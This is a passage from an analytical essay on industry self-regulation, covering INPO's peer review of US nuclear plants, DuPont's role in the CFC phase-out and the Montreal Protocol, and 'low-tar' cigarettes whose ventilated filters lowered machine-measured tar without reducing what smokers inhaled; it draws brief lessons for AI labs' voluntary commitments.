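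People in the industry tell this story as proof of INPO's clout, and the panel did get the management replaced, which the NRC might not have done. But INPO had been complaining for years before the NRC closed the plant, and its criticism of the restart plan mattered because the company needed the government's permission to restart. The National Commission described self-policing as a supplement to government oversight, not a substitute for it.

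### Did the plants get safer because of INPO?

The plants certainly ran better. Taylor and Wolak report that the industry's average capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum possible) rose from under 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. According to Wallace's figures, automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year in the 1980s to zero by 2011, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

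Radiation exposure and shutdowns are better measures of safety than the capacity factor, since a plant can produce more power by running when it should stop. But an emergency shutdown strains the equipment and is expensive to recover from, so a well-maintained plant tends to be both safer and more productive.

The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, but that is weaker evidence for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) than it sounds. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation before the accident at Three Mile Island, and American plants have run for roughly 4,500 more since. If the risk had never changed and exactly one meltdown was going to happen in all that time, the chance of its falling in the first 400 reactor-years would be about 8 percent. Even that figure overstates the case for INPO, because the industry founded INPO in response to the accident, so the accident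 was bound to come before INPO existed. Smaller, more frequent failures are more informative.

In *Learning by Accident?* (1996), David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell estimated the chance that a nuclear plant would have an unplanned outage at any given moment, given how long it had been running since the last one. According to Taylor and Wolak's summary, that chance was already falling as plants gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island, and the plants that had been most prone to outages improved the most.

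That is what one would expect if peers were pressing the worst performers to improve. But the worst plants also had the most room to improve, and some of their bad records may have been due to bad luck that would not have lasted. The regulator was pressing them too. David and colleagues describe how the NRC introduced a plan to redesign control rooms and increase training in the year after the accident. It also inspected plants more closely, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe.

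Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest study of INPO itself, describes a transformation in the industry's safety standards, operations and management, and treats it as a surprising success for regulation by a community of firms. The book is strong evidence about how pressure within the industry worked, since Rees had access to executives and to reports that outsiders rarely see. It can't show how plants would have performed without INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group.

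In an MIT thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) tried to get around this problem with a computer simulation. Khan modeled how information passes between INPO and the utilities and linked this to an existing model of a single utility. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that in the simulation, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The simulation shows that shared lessons could produce such gains if plants learn from one another as the model assumes, but it does not measure how much of the actual improvement came from INPO.

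There is some direct evidence about the regulator's contribution to safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licenses took the government 10 percent longer to review had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events per month once running, and the relationship held up under many controls. Regulators did not assign review times at random, so this doesn't prove that scrutiny caused the difference. It also concerns checks before a plant opens, while INPO mostly affects what happens afterward.

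The number of companies operating reactors also fell, from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012 by Taylor and Wolak's count, as large operators bought plants or ran them under contract. Experienced operators displaced less experienced ones, which could have raised standards without INPO. State regulators meanwhile began to pay utilities more for running their plants reliably.

Closures can also raise the average without making any plant better. If nine plants run at 90 percent of capacity and one at 50, closing the weak one lifts the average from 86 to 90. Cooper, a critic, finds in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* (2012) that the most frequent direct cause of early closure was economic, and that safety problems often led owners to look at the costs again. So some of the worst plants probably dropped out of the figures. But closures can't explain the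 outage results, which show that individual plants improved.

### What happened when safety had to compete with profit

The stewardship claim also requires firms to stay careful when care becomes expensive. This was tested around 2000, when about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Taylor and Wolak explain why this could be dangerous. A nuclear plant costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, and in a shortage the price of power can reach $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant earns almost $3 million an hour, which gives its owner a strong reason to put off a shutdown.

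Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change at unsold plants over the same period. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, including INPO and the NRC. Hausman found that safety improved and output rose after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics (2014), Hausman described the estimates as noisy because the unsafe events studied, which included unplanned emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, are rare, but said that the estimates held up under several ways of running the analysis.

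A reply, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), found a much smaller reduction in emergency shutdowns after correcting what it identified as problems with the data and method. The reduction was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Neither analysis found that the sales made plants less safe. That result may depend on the oversight both groups of plants shared, so it doesn't show that profit-seeking owners would have been as careful without that oversight.

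### What peer review missed

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had not been shared in the 1970s, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressurized water. The lid had been corroding for years while INPO continued its regular evaluations. The NRC had suspected cracks but let the owner, FirstEnergy, run the reactor for several weeks past the date by which it had wanted an inspection. FirstEnergy later accepted responsibility for its employees' false statements to the NRC about the lid.

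So INPO and the NRC, its government backstop, both failed. A self-policing body that depends on operators for information can miss a problem that an operator hides or has stopped looking for. The NRC at least had inspectors with legal powers, and it could punish false statements.

In 2002, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, in some cases to hide cracks in reactor components. Its top executives resigned, and it had to take all 17 of its reactors out of service for checks. TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators had founded in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, to spread peer review internationally.

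WANO's visiting teams can advise a plant, but WANO cannot order it to close. Its members answer to governments in some 30 countries, whose regulators vary greatly in strength. WANO had far less leverage than American operators had after Three Mile Island, when they could combine embarrassment, insurance terms and a regulator with the power to shut plants.

In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company had not raised the plant's defenses by March 2011, when a wave of about 14 meters knocked out the cooling systems and three reactors melted down. Cooper reports cost estimates of up to $250 billion and a 90 percent fall in TEPCO's share price. Within 14 months, every reactor in Japan had stopped.

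Japanese operators had therefore been as exposed to one another's accidents as American ones, but this didn't make them stop TEPCO. In *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC head Allison Macfarlane says the disaster followed years of collusion between the government and TEPCO, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. Cooper lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the flaws that accident reviews have found repeatedly, from Three Mile Island to Fukushima. WANO responded to the disaster by arranging more frequent reviews and extending them to emergency preparedness.

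Self-policing also tends to protect what the operators stand to lose. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* that American owners responded to Fukushima by spending many millions on portable pumps and generators, which help prevent a meltdown, but nothing on filters, which would reduce the harm to the public if one happened. Preventing a meltdown saves the reactor as well as the neighbors, whereas a filter mostly helps the neighbors, and the Price-Anderson Act limits the owners' liability to them.

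### The chemical industry tried it without sanctions

The chemical industry had a similar reason to clean up. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical firms everywhere. Canadian companies started a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association soon adopted it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that members hoped voluntary action on safety and pollution would improve the industry's poor public image.

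King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. Some theorists expected shared norms and imitation to make members behave better, while others expected firms to join for the reputation without making the effort. The evidence favored the second group. According to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and controlled for plant size and product type. Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

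A self-policing program can attract the dirtiest firms, because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Once they join, they can make little effort and still benefit from the cleaner members' reputation. INPO avoided the first problem by including every operator and the second by grading each one.

Members of the trade association also faced some pressure to comply. The National Commission notes that the association could expel them, and cites an analysis that credited informal pressure from leading firms for what success the program had. But the power to expel does little if members don't expect anyone to use it. INPO rarely needed its strongest measures, because utilities knew that a bad grade would reach their peers and their insurer, and that a serious problem would reach the NRC.

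Nuclear operators also found it easier to be candid. Ellis, who called his presentation an explanation of why the model "can't" be replicated, notes that utilities served separate regions and competed little, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. A single accident had also frightened all of them at once. Oil companies lacked several of these conditions, so the National Commission recommended a modified version and insisted that the government remain the main regulator. The same conditions matter for proposals to create a similar body for AI labs.

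### A smaller regulator and newcomers outside the club

In 2025, the United States had 94 operating reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found 91 of them in the NRC's best performance category and the other three in the second-best. Those ratings are public, unlike INPO's, so outsiders checking the industry's claims have to rely mostly on the regulator.

The regulator is now reducing its checks. Under executive orders from President Trump, the NRC is reorganizing to speed up licensing and encourage new plants. Nilsen reported in March 2026 on an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent while keeping the inspectors stationed permanently at each plant. An NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Capito (2026) said in *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* that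 by May the NRC had "re-baselined" its main oversight and inspection programs, with savings in staff and money. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported that the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh has defended the inspection cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's evaluations are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, and inspections that only repeat INPO's work may add little. Devanney argues that the NRC could disappear without harming the operation of existing plants. But Peach Bottom suggests that INPO's influence depended partly on a regulator willing to close a plant. As in the models of pre-emption, the success of a voluntary program has become an argument for weaker public rules.

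New companies also have weaker ties to INPO than the old utilities do. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO says it has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and is in early talks with another five, which together with existing participants would cover most of the leading firms.

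Some of the newcomers' reluctance to join INPO is reasonable, since INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors. Devanney adds that the big utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome competitors. But some newcomers have never built a reactor, and an accident at one of their plants could turn the public against everyone else's. Insurers, who use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, may eventually push them to join. Until then, a startup could operate without peer inspections and with fewer federal inspections than the utilities had when they built their safety record. The NRC gives peer inspections as its reason for cutting back its own.

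## Did DuPont lead the phase-out of CFCs?

DuPont claims that it led its industry out of a dangerous product. This is more ambitious than the nuclear operators' claim that careful firms made a dangerous industry safer while it kept running. DuPont's claim is also easier to test than most, because the company said in advance what would make it stop producing CFCs and reversed its final refusal within 20 days. The dates therefore help to separate its possible motives.

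CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them excellent refrigerants, spray-can propellants, foaming agents and solvents. The same stability lets them drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is left unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone screens out the sun's most harmful ultraviolet rays. A 1988 Los Angeles Times article, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, cited estimates that each 1 percent loss of ozone could raise skin cancer by 5 to 7 percent.

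A ton of CFCs does the same damage whoever made it, so the harm adds up much as the harm from cigarettes does. But CFCs also last so long that the amount in the atmosphere grows even when emissions are steady. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) puts the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-12, one of the most common, at about 140 years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in 1986 officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. If so, the atmosphere was gaining CFCs almost seven times as fast as it was losing them.

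### A promise with a condition

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would deplete ozone. DuPont had developed CFCs with General Motors and by then owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It had already invited other makers in 1972 to discuss where the gas ended up, and 19 companies went on to fund at least $20 million of outside research.

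DuPont promised in a June 1975 New York Times advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace (1997), in its position paper *Du Pont*, accuses the company of denying the problem, delaying action and then dominating the market for replacements. It notes that soon after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected to CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs.

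DuPont's customers moved first. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols and advertised the change. Competitors followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and almost every American company had switched by the time the government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Most European governments rejected the American approach, and their manufacturers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many plants, and CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that a national ban could hurt it without hurting its foreign rivals.

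In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the change. The pressure then eased as the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, from the 10 to 15 percent that scientists had previously expected, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This was a fair description of a market in which nobody paid for damage to the ozone layer, but DuPont was lobbying against the rules that would have changed that market.

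### From a freeze to a phase-out

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply every spring since at least 1981. Atmospheric models had not predicted a loss so large or so fast. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested.

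In September 1986 DuPont published a position statement supporting a treaty to limit worldwide emissions. The company still denied that current emissions posed any immediate hazard, and cited measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulation or the market supplied the incentive. The statement was a real but limited break with the past. If the EPA's 85 percent estimate was roughly right, a freeze would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without coming close to stopping it.

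The EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required producers to halve CFC output by about the end of the century. The same day, a research plane flew into the ozone hole. C&EN (1988), a chemical industry magazine, reported that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose to about 500 times its normal level as the ozone fell sharply.

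DuPont's next change of position took about a month, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*:

- **22 February 1988:** Three senators challenged DuPont to honor its promise from the 1970s.
- **4 March:** Heckert, now chairman, repeated the promise but refused to stop, because "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".
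- **15 March:** The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by the space agency NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter.
- **24 March:** DuPont announced that it would aim for a total phase-out. It gave no date.

DuPont's plants, prices and rivals did not change between 4 and 24 March, but the panel's report removed the strongest support for the company's position. In 1986 DuPont had relied on measurements that showed no lasting global ozone loss, and the panel now found a lasting loss over the places where most people live. DuPont also concluded from its own analysis that under the Montreal Protocol the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century, even if countries made the required cuts in five years instead of ten.

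### Did DuPont simply keep its promise?

DuPont said it had followed the science. The company's Dwight Bedsole told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effects that week. The timing partly supports this account. As soon as the panel published, Steed and McFarland recommended ending nearly all CFC production, and senior managers accepted the advice within days.

DuPont also had other options. Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the panel's findings were not conclusive and did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have insisted that the Montreal Protocol was a reasonable compromise, as most CFC-using industries did. Instead, it called for a complete phase-out six months before the head of the EPA, its regulator, who first did so in September (*The Nation*, Los Angeles Times, 1988).

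But the evidence had been arriving for some time. The ozone hole had been reported almost three years before Heckert wrote his refusal, and the research flights into it had taken place six months before. Heckert told the senators that no available measure showed how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. Yet at least one DuPont scientist, McFarland, was working on that question at the time, as the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. Maxwell and Briscoe don't say whether he had warned Heckert about what the panel would report.

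The promise left DuPont free to decide what counted as reputable evidence and when there was enough of it. If the company had named a threshold in 1975, such as a measured ozone loss of a certain size, and let an outside body judge whether it had been reached, the senators would have had little to argue about. Conditional promises by AI labs can have the same weakness. The promise also gave DuPont an answer to those who wanted CFCs banned while the science was uncertain. World CFC output reached 2.28 billion pounds in 1985, and DuPont supplied roughly a quarter of it.

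DuPont also took "stop" to mean an orderly transition, and it was still making CFCs in 1995, partly because of the government. It had planned to end production in 1994, but after American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars still needed the old refrigerant, the government asked it to continue for another year. Greenpeace objects that DuPont's 1992 pledge to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible covered only the United States and other developed countries.

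### Did DuPont act to avoid something worse?

After the 1978 aerosol ban, DuPont had good reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Papers accompanying *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe 1987), a White House memo on the coming treaty negotiations, listed domestic controls as an option, either instead of an international agreement or in addition to one. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol after American officials assured it that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

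DuPont's approach resembles the pre-emption model, in which firms volunteer some restraint to head off a stricter law. But DuPont supported a binding rule that also covered its rivals, so the public could enforce the restraint rather than rely on goodwill.

Fear of regulation also fits the timing of events in 1988. Congress was already considering bills that went further than the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would soon speed up the official timetable. The company denied that the senators' letter had influenced it. But when its officials visited senators on 24 March to explain the new policy, they did not visit Robert Stafford, who had initiated the letter.

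The report changed both the science and the likely response of politicians on the same day, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which mattered more to DuPont. DuPont's concern for its reputation also affected the timing. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont waited, and that DuPont should move first and take most of the credit.

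The case that DuPont feared lawsuits is much weaker. Maxwell and Briscoe discuss regulation at length but mention no suits over CFCs. A patient with skin cancer would have struggled to show that CFCs had caused it, let alone CFCs from one company. DuPont had endorsed a version of the 1980 Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites, so it understood that old products could become expensive. But this doesn't show that liability drove its decision.

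### How a leader can profit from leaving

Maxwell and Briscoe's main explanation is commercial. By the 1980s the two most common CFCs were cheap bulk chemicals that earned little. The replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, but they required sophisticated engineering and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to bring to market, so only a few large companies could make them. Customers would accept the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

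Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 100 units of CFCs at a price of 1 and a cost of 0.95 each, for a profit of 5. A replacement costs 5 to make and sells for 7. If every producer switches to replacements, many customers find other solutions and the company sells only 40 units, for a profit of 80 before the cost of new plants. If the company switches while its rivals go on selling CFCs at 1, it sells almost nothing. The company could therefore profit from leaving the CFC market, but only if its rivals left too.

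DuPont had a commercial reason to want a treaty as well as a new product. Falkner reports that DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest research effort in the industry. Greenpeace quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division, who said that regulators were about to eliminate 70 percent of a $3 billion market and that this created "tremendous market potential".

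A popular account says that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out, but the original patents had expired in the 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence. Andersen and colleagues also report a more extreme claim from skeptics of ozone science, that the producers had contrived the ozone theory to sell replacements. This claim is hard to reconcile with DuPont's fight against regulation, which lasted more than ten years.

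The profit explanation fits 1986 much better than March 1988. Between Heckert's refusal and his reversal, the prospects for substitutes improved only to the extent that the panel's report made stricter rules more likely. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had already chosen its direction in 1986 and that the later announcement only sped things up. This explains why the reversal came so easily, but not why Heckert refused in the first place, unless DuPont still wanted the slower transition it had favored at Montreal.

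DuPont's changes of position look more consistent if it put its shareholders first throughout and judged each step by its results. It emphasized scientific uncertainty while it defended CFCs, and the dangers of delay once it had committed to replacements. But almost any profitable decision would fit this account. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so its shareholders had little at stake whether or not it kept its promise.

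DuPont probably acted from all of these motives. The panel's report determined when it moved, the threat of regulation made waiting less attractive, and the prospect of new products made leaving affordable. Outsiders could not tell from DuPont's support for the treaty whether it cared about the ozone layer, which benefited either way, because a company interested only in profit might have done the same. When judging a stewardship claim, it therefore helps to check whether the leader will have something to sell after the exit. If it will, its support for the exit is easier to believe, but its advice about what should come next deserves more suspicion.

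### Did DuPont speed up the treaty?

The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. Falkner gives DuPont much of the credit. Governments had no program of their own to develop substitutes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was technically possible. When DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed a total phase-out, it became much harder for others to argue that the world could not manage without CFCs. Falkner even says that corporate decisions changed the debate more than any scientific or political development.

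The order of events is at least consistent with that view. In December 1988, after DuPont's announcement, Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out. In early 1989, the European Community and President Bush endorsed a phase-out by 2000 within a day of each other. Later that year, scientists and technical experts reported to governments that deep cuts were necessary and possible.

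But others were pushing in the same direction. In 1989, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut, Hoechst set itself a deadline of 1995. At the London conference the Europeans wanted to end production by 1997, while the United States and Japan held out for 2000. DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible, and the later date prevailed. So DuPont led on the goal of a total phase-out but was more cautious than Hoechst about when to reach it. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont urged the EPA to speed up in 1991, before Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995.

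Some of DuPont's customers moved faster than DuPont. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which producers had warned would be especially hard to replace. AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method in January 1988, two months before DuPont promised a phase-out. Other firms found ways to avoid the cleaning. According to Falkner, world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. One electronics manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that the firms preferred to move at their own pace rather than wait for DuPont.

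Andersen and colleagues largely present the phase-out as a success for these users. They are former officials and experts who worked on it, so they know it well but have an interest in its reputation. At the EPA, Andersen recruited engineers from companies that were already looking for alternatives, because they would carry more weight than academic consultants. The first technical assessment under the treaty excluded experts from the companies that made the chemicals. This partly answers Greenpeace's charge that the industry controlled the process, though Andersen and colleagues agree that the industry had earlier organized a ruthless campaign against the science.

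The 1990 revision would probably have happened without DuPont's announcement, because the new measurements were alarming and Germany was pressing for action. It might well have come later or allowed more exceptions. DuPont influenced its rivals but deserves only part of the credit for the phase-out.

### What took the place of CFCs

DuPont had two main replacements for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere, but they also contain some chlorine. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone. Both are strong greenhouse gases.

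HCFCs did help some users switch quickly. In April 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that makers of foam food packaging had agreed with environmental groups to move to a chemical, from DuPont and another producer, that cut the damage to ozone by 95 percent. DuPont argued that without such chemicals, users would keep buying CFCs for longer.

After investing in HCFCs, DuPont defended them against regulation much as it had defended CFCs. It warned Congress in 1990 that even the possibility of limits would discourage research. Congress imposed limits anyway, and DuPont accepted some of them the following year. International rules were looser. The London agreement contained only a request that countries stop using HCFCs by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In 1992 the American delegation won permission for their use in large buildings' air conditioners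 until 2030, and Falkner judges that DuPont and its French rival secured an outcome largely favorable to industry.

HFCs became standard in car air conditioners and American refrigerators, though there were alternatives for some of these uses. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which barely affect the climate. The German industry first campaigned against the idea and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. In the United States, safety rules on flammable refrigerants kept the technology out, and manufacturers had already committed to HFCs.

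DuPont steered only part of the market toward its products. Aerosol makers mostly chose hydrocarbons, and the electronics industry largely gave up fluorocarbons. Andersen and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of former CFC uses ended up with neither HFCs nor any other fluorinated gas, but concede that the treaty's technical committees sometimes over-promoted fluorocarbons and underrated hydrocarbons. DuPont's influence was strongest in refrigeration and air conditioning, where it had long worked closely with its customers. Those customers also made their own choices, and the world's carmakers jointly committed to an HFC before producers had begun to make it commercially.

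The switch to HFCs still greatly benefited the climate. Weight for weight, the HFC now most common in cars warms the climate about 86 percent less than CFC-12 did. A study that Andersen and colleagues describe estimated that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol was preventing warming equivalent to 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction the Kyoto climate treaty aimed for. Using hydrocarbons and other alternatives where they were practical could have avoided more warming.

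By 2013 DuPont also supported limits on HFCs. In *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, McFarland, who had sat on the Ozone Trends Panel, warned that unregulated growth in HFCs could reverse the treaty's benefits for the climate. He also presented DuPont's new refrigerants, one of which cut the warming effect by 99.7 percent. Countries agreed to phase down HFCs in 2016. DuPont had again backed limits on an old product when it had a more advanced one to sell.

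### Corporate environmentalism and its limits

Edgar Woolard, who succeeded Heckert in 1989, promoted what he called "corporate environmentalism", the idea that companies should lead on environmental problems instead of waiting for rules. The CFC phase-out became DuPont's main example. Linden, who calls DuPont an "unwitting villain turned hero", recalls that the EPA gave the company an award in 1990 for protecting the ozone layer.

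Outside CFCs, DuPont's environmental record looked worse. Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine critical of large companies, reported that DuPont and its subsidiaries discharged more than 348 million pounds of pollutants in 1989, the most of any American corporation and about 14 times as much as Dow Chemical. The total had risen by about 10 million pounds in a year. These figures don't account for toxicity or production volume, so they don't prove that DuPont's plants were the worst run, but they do show that its leadership on CFCs was a poor guide to its record on other products. In 1991 DuPont also rejected a shareholder proposal to sign the Valdez Principles, an outside code of environmental conduct.

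DuPont's later record on climate was better, at least by its own account. It told Congress that it had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 72 percent between 1990 and 2004, and it called for mandatory national limits. The 72 percent appears to cover only gases that the company itself released, which would leave out the HFCs that leaked from its customers' cars and refrigerators.

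## Why did "safer" cigarettes fail to make smoking safer?

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had something else to sell to the same customers, but cigarette makers in the 1950s had no such substitute. When researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies promised to make cigarettes less dangerous. In January 1954 the leading American manufacturers ran a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Smokers", promising to safeguard smokers' health, support independent research and publish the results. Over the following decades they sold filtered cigarettes, then "low-tar" and "light" ones, as steps toward safer smoking.

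The industry moved its customers to low-tar brands, which made up 83.5 percent of American cigarette sales by 2005, but those customers went on inhaling nearly as much tar as before. If these products had worked, they would have been a good example of displacement, with the same smokers buying a less harmful version of the same thing.

### The asbestos filter

Lorillard launched its Kent brand in 1952 with a new "Micronite" filter. Advertisements told smokers that Lorillard had found the material in an atomic energy plant, where it filtered impurities from the air, according to *Filter Factory*, a university exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. One advertisement called it "a pure, dust-free, completely harmless material". The material contained crocidolite, or blue asbestos, which many experts regard as the most hazardous kind of asbestos.

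Kent's filter reportedly removed 40 to 60 percent of the tar and nicotine, which is what smokers thought they were paying for. But the filter contained asbestos, a hazard that tar measurements could not detect. Americans smoked more than 13 billion Kents between 1952 and 1957, according to the exhibition. Nobody knows whether these smokers inhaled asbestos, or whether they have had more cancer than people who smoked other brands. Lorillard later admitted that during those years it knew of medical literature linking mineral fibers, including asbestos, to respiratory injuries.

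Lorillard changed the filter in 1957 and said the new version tasted better. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Greatest Health Protection in Cigarette History* suggests commercial reasons for the change, as the original was expensive to make and too dense for most smokers. Filters that held back a lot of smoke were hard to sell, and the ones that succeeded let smokers get the smoke they wanted.

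### How a cigarette passed the test

In the 1960s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, adopted a standard way to measure tar. A machine took a two-second puff of fixed size once a minute, and a laboratory weighed the tar it collected. At about the same time, manufacturers began to put tiny holes in their filters, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. If half of each puff is air from the holes, the machine collects roughly half as much tar, even though the tobacco is the same.

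People smoke for nicotine, so they don't smoke the way the testing machine does. When a cigarette gives them less nicotine than they are used to, they compensate by drawing harder, covering the filter holes or lighting another one. Tar and nicotine travel in the same smoke, so a smoker who makes up the missing nicotine takes in the missing tar too. David Burns, who edited the government's main review of low-tar cigarettes, told CancerNetwork that the holes sat exactly where smokers could block them with their lips or fingers. He called this "the perfect cigarette" from the industry's point of view, because companies could advertise less tar and still deliver a satisfying dose of nicotine.

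Burns's review was the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually known as Monograph 13. It found that smokers smoke low-yield cigarettes more intensively to get the nicotine that sustains their addiction. According to Internet Scout's short summary of the same title, cancer rates had fallen because fewer people smoked, and 50 years of changes in cigarette design had done little for public health.

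Robinson, Stiles and colleagues (2002), in *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake of 'tar'*, questioned whether compensation cancels the benefit for the weakest brands. They worked for R.J. Reynolds, which sold such brands, but their question was reasonable. There is a limit to how hard a smoker can draw, so some people who smoke very diluted cigarettes may well take in less tar.

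A modest benefit can disappear if a light cigarette keeps some smokers from quitting. Suppose the cigarette yields 60 percent less tar in machine tests, but smokers make up 90 percent of the difference. They then inhale 94 percent as much tar as before. If harm is proportional to tar, the brand does net harm once it keeps more than 6 percent of its customers from quitting. If smokers make up only 70 percent of the difference, that threshold rises to 18 percent.

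Surveys suggest that many customers were thinking about quitting. In one, 30 percent of "light" smokers and nearly half of "ultra light" smokers said they chose those brands partly as a step toward giving up. Another study found that people who smoked lights to reduce their health risks were significantly less likely to quit than people who smoked regular cigarettes. This doesn't prove that lights kept them smoking, since people reluctant to quit may have been more drawn to lights. But with a threshold as low as 6 percent, even a small effect on quitting would matter.

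### The cancers changed too

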